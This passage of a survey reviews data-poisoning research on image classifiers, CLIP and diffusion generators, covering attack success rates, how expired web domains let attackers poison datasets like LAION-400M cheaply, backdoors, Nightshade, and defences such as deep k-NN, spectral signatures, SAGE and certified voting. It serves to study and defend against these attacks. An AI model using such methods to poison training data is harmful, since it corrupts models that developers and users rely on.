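Newer tests on deep networks often report higher success rates than the 2020 benchmark. Han and colleagues followed its protocol for targeted attacks and found that gradient matching succeeded on ResNet-18 in 75% of trials with a pixel limit of 8 and in all trials with a limit of 22. The benchmark's success rate was 45% for the same architecture and budget with a limit of 8. Han and colleagues ran only 20 trials per setting, which gives a standard error of about 10 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

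Their tests of last-layer training are harder to compare with the benchmark. The victim trained on the full CIFAR-10 set with 500 poisons, 20 times as many as in the benchmark, and reached about 95% accuracy, compared with the benchmark's 80%.

Results have changed most for clean-label backdoors. In the benchmark, neither of the two older backdoors succeeded in any of 100 trials on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. With the same architecture and a 1% budget, Han and colleagues measured success rates of 91% for Narcissus, which optimises the trigger, and 90% to 94% for three versions of Wicked Oddities, which selects the most useful images to carry a trigger. They trained the victim models with augmentation and ran each attack with its default settings, so these backdoors did not have to meet the benchmark's pixel limit.

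Xu and colleagues objected to averaging over random targets, as the benchmark also does. They ran gradient matching on 100 airplane pictures with each of the nine wrong labels. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded every time on 59% of these 900 combinations and less than 40% of the time on 17%. A larger budget only partly made up for a difficult target. Poisoning 5% of the data instead of 1% raised success from 64% to 73% on ten hard targets, while 0.1% was enough for 70% on ten easy ones.

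Some of the easy targets needed little or no poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and label in Xu and colleagues' main experiment, a network trained without poison already gave the attacker's label. They left these out of one later analysis but included them in their total of 72,000 attacks, which somewhat exaggerates the gap between easy and hard targets. The pattern also held on a second architecture, VGG-13, but not on TinyImageNet, where the targets that looked easiest were sometimes the hardest to attack. The researchers suspect that 500 images per class are too few for a network's behaviour during training to be informative.

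One recent comparison, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tests logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on small greyscale images, but no deep networks. Its backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, but they used false labels and poisoned 5% to 20% of the training data. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey appeared five years after the benchmark, still list standardised tests among the field's needs.

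### Could an outsider get poisons into a training set?

All these experiments start with the poisons already in the training data. The attacker usually alters images the victim was going to use anyway. Xu and colleagues note that this is easier than adding new images, because altering images also removes some of the clean data that would work against the attack.

Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated how much of a scraped dataset one party might control by searching Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counting how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, or about 8 on average. In a dataset with ten equal classes, 8% of one class is 0.8% of all the images, close to the share usually poisoned in experiments. With 1,000 equal classes it is 0.008%, far below the 0.05% poisoned in the ImageNet test of gradient matching. The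 attacker would also have to be the largest source or break into it.

An attacker can poison some very large datasets more cheaply. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Their maintainers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user downloads them from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have since expired, and anyone who registers one can choose what later users download from it.

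For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of it, and at least 0.6% of FaceScrub, a 2014 face dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but $1,000 would still have bought control of 0.1% of the 747-million-image COYO-700M on the day it was released. The researchers bought a few of the domain names that had hosted images and logged requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

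They also tested whether poisoning such a small share of the data could do harm. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions suited the attack, then trained a CLIP model on the result. With 0.00025% of the data poisoned, the attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The 60% figure is rough because they trained a single model and tried ten classes.

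An attacker who can replace pictures in this way has little need for clean-label methods. The caption stays the same when the picture changes, so the attacker can in effect mislabel any picture, as long as nobody checks it again. Feature collision and gradient matching matter more when someone labels the pictures after the attacker has placed them.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each original file. If a downloaded picture has a different code, the user can discard it. The researchers added this check as an option to the most popular download tool.

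The check stops such replacements but discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the mismatched pictures had presumably been resized or saved again. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper still came without hashes. A hash also cannot protect against a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it, which is how a clean-label attacker would most naturally work.

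Many companies don't use web data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI. About 72% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 7% said that it was public. Closed datasets can still contain public material. Of the respondents with closed data, 17% took more than half of it from public sources, while 47% took none.

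Grosse and colleagues criticise poisoning research for assuming too much access, since most of the papers they considered altered at least 10% of the training data. This is a fair objection to many attacks on overall accuracy, but it applies less to targeted clean-label attacks, which typically alter 1% or less of the data, though often a large part of one class. Their survey also can't show how much of the public data a single attacker could control.

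### Evidence of real attacks

Claims that poisoning already happens in practice are common but vague. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a review of the field, says that several sources confirm it, and Grosse and colleagues mention cases from an earlier survey of practitioners. Neither describes the method used, so neither is evidence that anyone has used optimised clean-label poisons against a deployed classifier. The closest documented cases are the tests on Google Cloud AutoML, in which researchers uploaded poisoned data to train their own models.

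Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already exploited lapsed websites by searching two datasets for sites that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in the other dataset, where the new owner was showing advertisements. They wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Their search would have missed any poisons that were online before the datasets were compiled. In LAION-400M it could also have missed very slight changes, because they had no original files to compare.

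## Which defences work, and what can be proved about them?

A defender can look for poisons in the training set and discard them, or train in a way that limits their effect. Both approaches have stopped published attacks in tests, but they often discard clean data or lower accuracy, and attackers have found ways around several of these defences. Some defences have mathematical guarantees, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantees against arbitrary poisons cover far fewer poisons than most attacks use.

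### Comparing each image with its neighbours

A feature-collision poison may have the label "frog" but lie among the airplanes in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this mismatch to filter training data in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training image, the defender finds the k nearest neighbours in feature space and discards the image if its label is not the most common one among them.

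The filter works only if k is large enough. Suppose 50 poison frogs surround one airplane. With k = 10, a poison's neighbours may all be other poisons labelled "frog", in which case the filter keeps it. With k above 100, the other 49 poisons can't form a majority, and if the remaining neighbours are airplanes, the filter discards all 50. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the exact number of poisons.

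Peri and colleagues tested the deep k-NN filter on 16 sets of 50 blended poisons, each of which had fooled an undefended AlexNet. With k = 5,000, the number of training images per class, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. None of the 16 attacks succeeded. A simpler filter, which discards the images furthest from the average features of their class, removed 395 poisons and stopped half the attacks. Against Convex Polytope, deep k-NN again removed nearly all the poisons, but also 4.3% of the clean images.

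The defender had an important advantage in these tests because the network that computed the features was trained only on clean data. A victim who trains from scratch has no such network unless they trust someone else's.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that the filter also missed most poisons when they outnumbered the training images from the target's own class. The filter is weaker, too, when the target belongs to none of the training classes, because no cluster of similar images surrounds it to outvote the poisons. In one test, the filter stopped the attack completely only when k was above 150, and it then discarded more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

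### Looking for a group that stands apart

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are filters designed to find backdoors. Poisons that share a trigger tend to have similar features, so they may form a group within their class.

Activation clustering takes the features of all training images with a given label, divides them into two clusters, and flags the smaller one. This finds the poisons if the clearest division within the class is between poisoned and clean images. Otherwise, the smaller cluster may just contain images with an unusual background.

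The spectral signatures defence uses a direction in feature space, instead of a cluster, to identify suspected poisons. The defender subtracts the class's average features from each image's features and finds the direction in which the differences vary most. Each image's score is the square of its position along that direction, and the defender discards the images with the highest scores.

For example, suppose a class has 90 clean images at 0 along some direction and 10 poisons at 10. The average is 1, and each image's score is its squared distance from the average, so the clean images score 1 and the poisons score 81. The variance along this direction is 9. If the clean images have a variance below 9 in every other direction, the method finds the poisons. But if lighting produces a variance of 25 in another direction, the method ranks the images by lighting instead.

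Jagielski and colleagues tested both filters against subpopulation attacks. The next table shows the worst-hit cluster in each dataset, with last-layer training on UTKFace and full fine-tuning on IMDB. For each genuine member of the cluster, the attacker added one poison on UTKFace and two on IMDB.

| | UTKFace, activation clustering | UTKFace, spectral signatures | IMDB, activation clustering | IMDB, spectral signatures |
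|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons found | 100% | 45.0% | 44.7% | 13.3% |
| Training data removed | 25.7% | 15% | 31.1% | 15% |
| Target damage before | 22.2 | 22.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Target damage after | 18.8 | 29.0 | 47.7 | 51.7 |

On UTKFace, activation clustering removed roughly 1,800 training examples, about 40 of them poisoned. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to the loss of clean data, which also raised the error on people outside the targeted group by 3.8 percentage points. On IMDB, spectral signatures removed slightly fewer poisons than discarding 15% of the reviews at random would have. The small changes in target damage on UTKFace mean little, because the targeted group probably had only a few dozen test images.

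### Removing the examples a model gets wrong

TRIM, a defence against attacks on overall accuracy, uses the training loss. The defender estimates the number of poisons, m, and follows these steps:

1. Train a model on all n examples.
2. Calculate the loss on every example and keep the n − m examples with the lowest loss.
3. Retrain on those, then recalculate the loss on all n examples and choose again.
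4. Stop when the selection no longer changes.

TRIM discards the training examples with the highest loss, which works if the poisons remain hard to fit. Jagielski and colleagues built a small dataset in which they don't. It had three groups of 20 examples each, and the attacker added 30 mislabelled examples to one group. Since the poisons outnumbered the genuine examples in that group, a logistic regression model learned the false label for it. The genuine examples then had the highest loss, so TRIM discarded them and made the attack more damaging.

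SEVER, a related defence, scores examples by their gradients instead of their loss. It looks for directions in which a few gradients are unusually large. Jagielski and colleagues tested both defences on UTKFace with last-layer training and gave both the exact number of poisons as an input. The table gives target damage in percentage points for four groups, with two poisons per genuine member.

| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
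|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM removed all the damage from the first group and none from the fourth. On average, it reduced the damage from 33 points to about 12. That is better than the small example would suggest, since the poisons outnumbered the genuine members here too. But the defender can't tell in advance which groups TRIM will protect. With one poison per member, TRIM reduced the average damage only from 19 points to about 14. On IMDB, it made no difference with last-layer training and reduced the damage by about 8 points with full fine-tuning.

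### Training so that poisons matter less

A defender can also leave poisons in the training set and change how the network learns from them. The option that needs the least extra computation is strong data augmentation, such as CutMix or mixup. Mixup blends random pairs of training images and their labels, so the network rarely sees a poison exactly as the attacker made it.

However, an attacker can prepare for augmentation by applying it while crafting the poisons. Gradient matching regained most of its success against ordinary shifting and flipping this way.

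Another defence limits how much any single example can change the weights. The victim computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, meaning that any gradient longer than a fixed limit is shortened to that limit. If a poison's gradient has length 10 and an ordinary image's has length 0.5, the poison contributes 20 times as much to the weight update without clipping, but only twice as much with a limit of 1. The victim can then add random noise to hide the poison's remaining influence.

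Clipping changes a gradient's length but not its direction, so it should be less effective against gradient matching, which relies on hundreds of poisons whose gradients point in a chosen direction. Adding more noise would help, but it would also make it harder for the network to learn from rare clean images.

In 2021 Geiping and collaborators adapted adversarial training to defend against poisoning. During training, the victim repeatedly treats some images in a batch as targets, turns the other images into poisons against them, and trains on the modified batch with correct labels. The network learns to classify the targets correctly even when poisons are present. Crafting new poisons throughout training requires much more computation, and the defence may not protect against attacks that differ from the simulated ones.

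During training, EPIC groups examples by their gradients and removes those that are isolated from the rest. The idea is that an effective poison changes the network's weights in a way that few clean images do. Poisons whose gradients resemble those of clean images can stay because they should do little harm.

### What a few confirmed poisons can add

Most filters rely on assumptions about what a poison looks like. SAGE (Han et al., 2026) instead starts from examples that someone has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the defender has only 22 of them: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

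Training a classifier on 22 images would overfit badly, so SAGE compares images instead. Han and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 to give similar features to images of the same class, then froze it. Because CIFAR-100 is a separate dataset, the poisons cannot influence these features. For each unchecked image i, the defender calculates

g_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij)

where j runs over the checked images, s_ij is the cosine similarity between the features of i and j, and g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The number τ, learned during training, controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender discards the image if g_i is at least 0.5.

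Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.9, g_i is about 0.85 and the defender discards it. If its similarity to both poisons is only 0.6, g_i is about 0.21 and the defender keeps it.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with other defences, using 500 poisons among 50,000 images and an ε of 16. The table gives the attack success rate over 20 trials, with accuracy on clean test images in brackets.

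| Attack | No defence | Deep k-NN | EPIC | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, last layer | 25% (94.6%) | 10% (94.3%) | 0% (94.7%) | 0% (93.9%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, last layer | 100% (94.6%) | 0% (93.9%) | 15% (94.6%) | 0% (93.8%) |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 95% (94.9%) | 10% (90.1%) | 5% (87.9%) | 5% (89.9%) |

The defences differed much more in what they discarded. The next table gives the average number of images each one removed, with the number of poisons among them in brackets.

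| Attack | Deep k-NN | EPIC | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 273 (85) | 9,190 (454) | 769 (497) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 363 (176) | 9,237 (481) | 832 (496) |
| Gradient matching | 225 (39) | 20,174 (60) | 897 (480) |

Deep k-NN stopped every Bullseye Polytope attack even though it found only about a third of the poisons. It may have removed the ones that mattered most, since a poison surrounded by examples of the target's class is both the easiest to detect and the most useful to the attacker.

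The gradient-matching results are harder to explain. EPIC discarded 40% of the images but only 12% of the poisons, far fewer than random removal would have, yet the attack nearly always failed. Deep k-NN discarded less than 0.5% of the images, but accuracy fell by almost 5 points, which the loss of so little data can't explain. Every defended network in this test was at least 4 points less accurate than the undefended one. Some other difference in training may therefore have lowered both accuracy and attack success, in which case the defences were less effective against this attack than they appear in the table.

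SAGE's ability to find the poisons doesn't depend on that explanation. It found at least 480 of the 500 in all three cases, but only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons on TinyImageNet, where it lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%, a difference of four trials.

SAGE lowered the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from 90–94% to 13–46% and reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Activation clustering nearly eliminated one of these backdoors but had almost no effect on the other three.

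The main difficulty with SAGE is obtaining the two confirmed poisons. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 200 will contain two poisons on average. But Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered features and correct labels. At that rate, a defender would have to check about 1,400 images to find two by eye. A defender investigating an attack that has already happened may find them sooner.

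The checked clean images must also cover the classes evenly. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead, SAGE discarded roughly eight to ten times as many clean images.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers plan for it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed this for filters that use nearest neighbours, training loss or unusual directions in the data. Their attacks placed poisons close together, so that none looked like an outlier, and kept them within the filter's limits. These experiments mainly used linear classifiers, but deep k-NN, TRIM and spectral signatures rely on the same kinds of signs.

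*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) cites that work when warning that defences based on rules of thumb have failed against adaptive attackers. The other two works it cites for this are about adversarial examples, where many defences that seemed strong also failed.

Deep k-NN and EPIC often stopped clean-label attacks that were designed without a defence in mind. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks, which is too sweeping for attacks of this kind but may be more accurate when attackers adapt to the defence.

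Han and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on SAGE. They point out that an attacker could make the poisons differ more from one another, so that two confirmed examples would reveal less about the rest. This might also weaken the attack, but nobody yet knows by how much.

### Voting with a guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no attack below a certain size, including one that nobody has invented yet, can change a model's answer on a given input.

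Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by voting. The defender divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate network on each, and outputs the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part using only the image itself, for instance the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by k. Inserting one poisoned image therefore changes only one part and can affect only one vote.

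Suppose there are 250 parts, and on some test image 150 networks vote "airplane", 60 vote "frog" and 40 vote for other classes. In the worst case, each inserted poison turns one "airplane" vote into a "frog" vote. After 44 insertions, "airplane" still leads by 106 votes to 104. A 45th would produce a tie, which goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed order. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to remain "airplane" for up to 44 insertions, or 45 if "airplane" comes before "frog" in that order.

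If the winning class has n_1 votes and a rival has n_2, the rival can't overtake it with fewer than (n_1 − n_2)/2 changed votes. The proof holds regardless of how the poisons look or how the attacker made them. It requires training to be completely repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the images in each part and fixed every random choice.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the altered version to a different one. In the example, the guarantee therefore covers only 22 altered images. This is the relevant number for most clean-label experiments, since they alter existing images.

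The drawback is that each network trains on only a small share of the data. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. "Certified size" is the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images still receive the correct label.

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
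| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the clean test images, so there is no certified size by this measure. Even the best result protects against only nine insertions, or four altered images, among 50,000. Most attacks on CIFAR-10 use hundreds of poisons. A standard network reaches about 95% accuracy, so the guarantee costs roughly 25 points. (Levine and Feizi used an older design, which accounts for some of that gap.)

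Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples. With 3,000 parts of 20 digits each, the vote was 93.4% accurate and the certified size was 509.

If the attacker can change labels but not images, the defender can learn features from every image without using labels, then train only the final classifiers on separate parts of the training set. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate, and its predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. It offers no protection against clean-label poisons, which alter the images.

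The 392 figure is also of little use for judging subpopulation attacks that flip existing labels, because it is a median over the test set. The attacker chooses one small group, and the vote on that group may be close. The impossibility theorem for subpopulation attacks gives a reason to expect that rare groups will be hard to defend.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the voting method by using each example to train several networks. One poisoned example can then affect several votes, but the planned overlap can still produce larger guarantees.

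### Guarantees for small changes

Clean-label attackers change each pixel only slightly. Randomised smoothing can use this limit, while voting over separate parts of the data doesn't, because it allows for poisons of any kind. In randomised smoothing, the defender trains many networks, each on a random sample of the data with random noise added, and averages their predictions. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, the noisy versions of the clean and poisoned datasets are hard to tell apart, so the average can't change much.

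The early guarantees from this approach were tiny. Levine and Feizi report that one method, tested on 13,007 images of two digits, certified robustness only to a total change equivalent to two pixels across the whole training set.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend smoothing to certificates that can combine limits on the number of altered examples, the size of the changes to each image and label, and the size of the trigger in a test image. Such certificates fit clean-label attacks much better than a guarantee against arbitrary images does. Earlier methods needed a new proof for each combination of noise and attack. Rose and Oprea instead calculate how far each limited change can shift the noisy data, then combine these bounds automatically.

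Training with clipped, noisy gradients can also provide certificates. The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. The same limit applies to a poisoned example, but the guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows.

### How much poison can any learner bear?

The small guarantees on CIFAR-10 might reflect a weak defence or a basic limit on learning. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture such a limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*: if even the best learner needs n clean examples to classify an input reliably, then with N training examples no defence can withstand more than about N/n poisons.

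"About" here means up to an unspecified constant factor. If a task needs 1,000 examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50 poisons. The attacker in the conjecture knows how the clean data are distributed and can remove examples as well as insert them.

If two possible data distributions differ in 1% of their examples and require different answers on some input, a learner needs on the order of 100 examples before it is likely to see one that shows which distribution is real. An attacker can make a training set of 50,000 examples from one distribution look like it came from the other by changing about 1% of them, or 500. This matches the conjecture, which predicts 50,000 divided by 100.

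Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, there are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of m examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input. In a training set of N examples, each input appears about N/m times, so an attacker has to change only those copies to change the prediction for that input. They also prove the conjecture for Gaussian classes with equal spread in every direction. It remains unproven for real images.

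If the conjecture is true, voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data is close to the best possible defence. A defender can give each network the n examples it needs, which allows N/n networks. The attacker then has to change a fixed share of their votes. Improving the guarantee then means finding networks that learn from less data.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of data efficiency by training with stronger augmentation. On CIFAR-10, each network needed only half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the defender could split the training data into twice as many parts. This roughly doubled the certified number of poisons without a loss of accuracy. On German traffic signs, the certified number more than tripled. These results are good evidence that data efficiency matters, but doubling a guarantee of nine poisons still leaves it far below the number used in most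 attacks.

Levine and Feizi's results for changed labels fit the same pattern. With features learned from all the unlabelled images, a classifier trained on 50 labels was 75.8% accurate, compared with 23.2% for a network trained on 50 images alone. The number of label changes it was certified to withstand was correspondingly large. A trustworthy source of features may therefore help a defender more than a better voting rule.

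### Exact certificates and the models they reach

The voting proof assumes that a single poison can always change a network's vote. In practice, a network may resist many poisons, so the true limit, which an exact certificate gives, can be much higher than the one the proof gives.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many label changes are needed to flip each classifier's vote, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the result. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2. The ordinary certificate covers two or three changed labels, depending on how ties are settled. But if flipping any one vote takes 20 label changes, the attacker needs 60 to flip even three votes, the minimum needed to affect the result, so the new certificate covers at least 59.

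On CIFAR-10, the prediction for the median test image withstood up to 26.5% more label changes when the data was divided into ten parts with this extra information than when it was divided into 1,000 parts without it. A defender may therefore not need to divide the data so finely. The certificates cover only changed labels and are exact only for infinitely wide networks. Such a network trains like a simpler method that compares examples using a fixed measure of similarity, which makes the calculation possible. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use looser bounds, which they note can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

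*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) covers changes to both images and labels and doesn't assume an infinitely wide network. It expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Any solution the software finds is a working attack, and any upper limit it proves on the damage is a valid guarantee. The certificate is exact when the damage from the best attack found equals the proven limit. The certificate applies to one choice of initial weights and one order of the training examples.

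The method can describe networks with several layers, but Sosnin and colleagues tested it only on models with a single linear layer, 80 to 320 training examples and at most ten input features. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the software could prove within one hour which attack was the worst possible only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. It still gave valid guarantees for larger attacks, whereas earlier methods that use looser bounds could not guarantee any correct answers in these tests.

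## Do the attacks work on image generators?

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and a targeted attack succeeds when one picture crosses the boundary between two of them. An image generator makes a new picture each time it gets a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", and has no fixed labels or boundaries between them. Researchers therefore measure how often a prompt produces a picture of the wrong thing, usually by having another model identify what each picture shows.

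These success rates aren't directly comparable to those for classifiers. A rate of 90% usually means that 90% of the pictures were wrong, and many of the pictures may come from one poisoned model. Even without poisoning, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to show the requested object about 9% of the time in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025). That paper also counts any wrong object as a success, whereas *Poison Frogs* counted only the label the attacker wanted.

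Most of the generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which learn from pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion first uses an encoder to compress each picture into a shorter list of numbers, z. During training, the trainer adds random noise n to z, and a network h tries to predict the noise from the noisy numbers and the caption c. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖n − h(z + σn, σ, c)‖²

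where σ is the strength of the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes the noise it predicts for the prompt in many small steps, and decodes the result. It learns what "dog" looks like from the values of z that come with captions about dogs.

### Encoders that match pictures to text

Models such as CLIP fall between classifiers and generators. CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Training raises f(a) · g(b) when picture a and caption b belong together and lowers it when they don't. To classify a picture, the user writes a description of each class and picks the one that best matches the picture, so the user chooses the labels after training.

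*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes an attack on contrastive models that adds the target picture itself to the training data with false captions. To make the model classify the picture as a basketball, the attacker uses many different captions that mention basketballs. With only one caption, training could match the pair by changing the caption's features instead of the picture's, but with many, changing the picture's features is easier.

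Three poisons among 3 million captioned pictures succeeded 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 poisons succeeded 20% of the time. A backdoor needed about 300 poisons among 3 million pictures to succeed 50% of the time.

Carlini and Terzis contrast these budgets with the roughly 1% that clean-label attacks on classifiers needed. The comparison is uneven because their attacker chooses the captions and can put the target in the training set. With the same abilities, a targeted attack on a classifier is easy too. The attack is practical because nobody reviews the captions in these datasets by hand. Carlini and colleagues' later attack on LAION-400M worked without control of the captions but used 1,000 poisons.

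### Nightshade

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) applied feature collision to image generators in *Nightshade*. They propose it as a tool for artists whose work companies scrape despite being asked not to, so the "attacker" may be an artist protecting their own pictures.

Suppose the attacker wants the prompt "dog" to produce cats. They collect pictures of dogs with captions that clearly describe dogs, and use a generator to make pictures of typical cats. They then alter each dog picture until its features match those of one of the cat pictures, while keeping the visible difference below a limit so that the caption is still accurate.

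Such a poison closely resembles one from *Poison Frogs*, but its effect is different because a generator turns text into pictures, while a classifier assigns labels to pictures. In a generator, the poison changes what the word "dog" produces, whereas in a classifier it changes the label of the picture whose features it copies.

Nightshade corrupts a concept instead of one input, so the attacker needs enough poisons to compete with the ordinary pictures of that concept. Shan and colleagues use generated images of cats because these resemble one another, so the poisons all push training in a similar direction. If they used varied photographs of cats, the effects would partly cancel out.

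People usually train latent diffusion models with the encoder frozen, which also helps the attacker because the victim's training then can't undo the collision. The same is true when the victim trains only the last layer of a classifier.

### How many poisons does a concept need?

An image generator may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but any particular thing appears in few of them. Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of about 600 million captioned pictures, each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions.

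They tested the attack on four generators. The next table gives results for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, including how far the damage spread to other concepts. They measured distance between the concepts' text features and used CLIP to judge the pictures.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
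| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" also damages the images a model generates for "puppy" or "wolf". This helps an attacker who wants to make the model worse, and a trainer can't repair the damage just by blocking one word. It also makes the attack less precise than one on a classifier, where most other predictions stay the same.

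The small number of poisons needed depends on how the victim model was trained. For SDXL, Shan and colleagues continued training a finished model on 100,000 clean pictures plus the poisons. A concept that appears in 0.04% of captions would have about 40 clean pictures in that set, so 100 poisons could outnumber them. In the full set of 600 million pictures, it would have about 240,000. The result is therefore good evidence about attacks on a model being updated with a modest amount of new data, but it doesn't reliably show how many poisons an attacker would need in the original training run.

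A smaller model trained from scratch on a million captioned pictures provides better evidence on that point. The attacked concepts had an average of 2,260 related clean pictures each, and a few hundred poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt most of the output. If the model had reproduced the proportions in its data, 200 poisoned pictures added to 2,260 clean ones would have affected about 8% of the results. Each poisoned picture evidently influenced the model more than a clean one did, as Shan and colleagues intended.

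Attacks on many concepts can together degrade a generator as a whole. After Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts, SDXL scored worse than a generator from 2017 on both image quality and match with the prompt, even for concepts they had not attacked. But at 100 poisons per concept, this would take 25,000 poisons, which is a large number next to the 100,000 clean pictures.

Researchers disagree about how well the poisons work on a generator the attacker doesn't know. Shan and colleagues report that attacks with 200 poisons had success rates of at least 72% when the attacker and the victim used different models. Wu and colleagues, whose team includes Shan, later wrote that clean-label poisons made for one generator are likely to have little effect on others, because the attacker has to know the feature space. The measured rates are stronger evidence than Wu and colleagues' general remark,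 but they come from only four models, all from 2023 or earlier. A newer model with a different encoder could be much harder to poison.

### Finding and removing the changes

Anyone can run the Nightshade software, including the companies it is meant to stop. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used it and similar tools to alter pictures, then trained a network to recognise the changes. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and could also remove the changes.

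*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes how LightShed works. Its network estimates the pattern added to a picture, ignoring the picture's content. If the estimate contains enough information to suggest a real pattern, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the estimate from it.

Their analysis suggests that Nightshade's changes are so easy to find partly because, unlike random noise, they follow the picture's structure and have regular patterns that a network can learn. Using Nightshade with Glaze, a tool that disguises an artist's style, made the changes easier to detect.

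A trainer may not need a specialised tool to remove protection from pictures. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". This defeated six kinds of protection, and more capable models generally worked better. The researchers twice tried to design protective changes that would survive this editing, but both attempts failed. They did not test Nightshade, although they did defeat Mist, another tool that alters pictures to disrupt diffusion models.

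Passing every picture in a web-scale dataset through a large image model would take a lot of computation, so trainers have reason to look for altered pictures first. Pleimling and colleagues point out that artists have the harder task, because once a picture is online, they can't update it to resist a removal method that someone invents later.

### When software writes the captions

Many developers no longer train on the captions they find on the web. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 generators and found that, since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, every one with documented training data used a vision-language model to write captions. This defeats the simplest attacks, such as replacing a picture of a cat with one of a statue and keeping the cat caption, because the model writes a new caption about a statue. Nightshade's captions are already correct, and its changes to the images usually don't fool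 the captioning model, so its poisons survive recaptioning.

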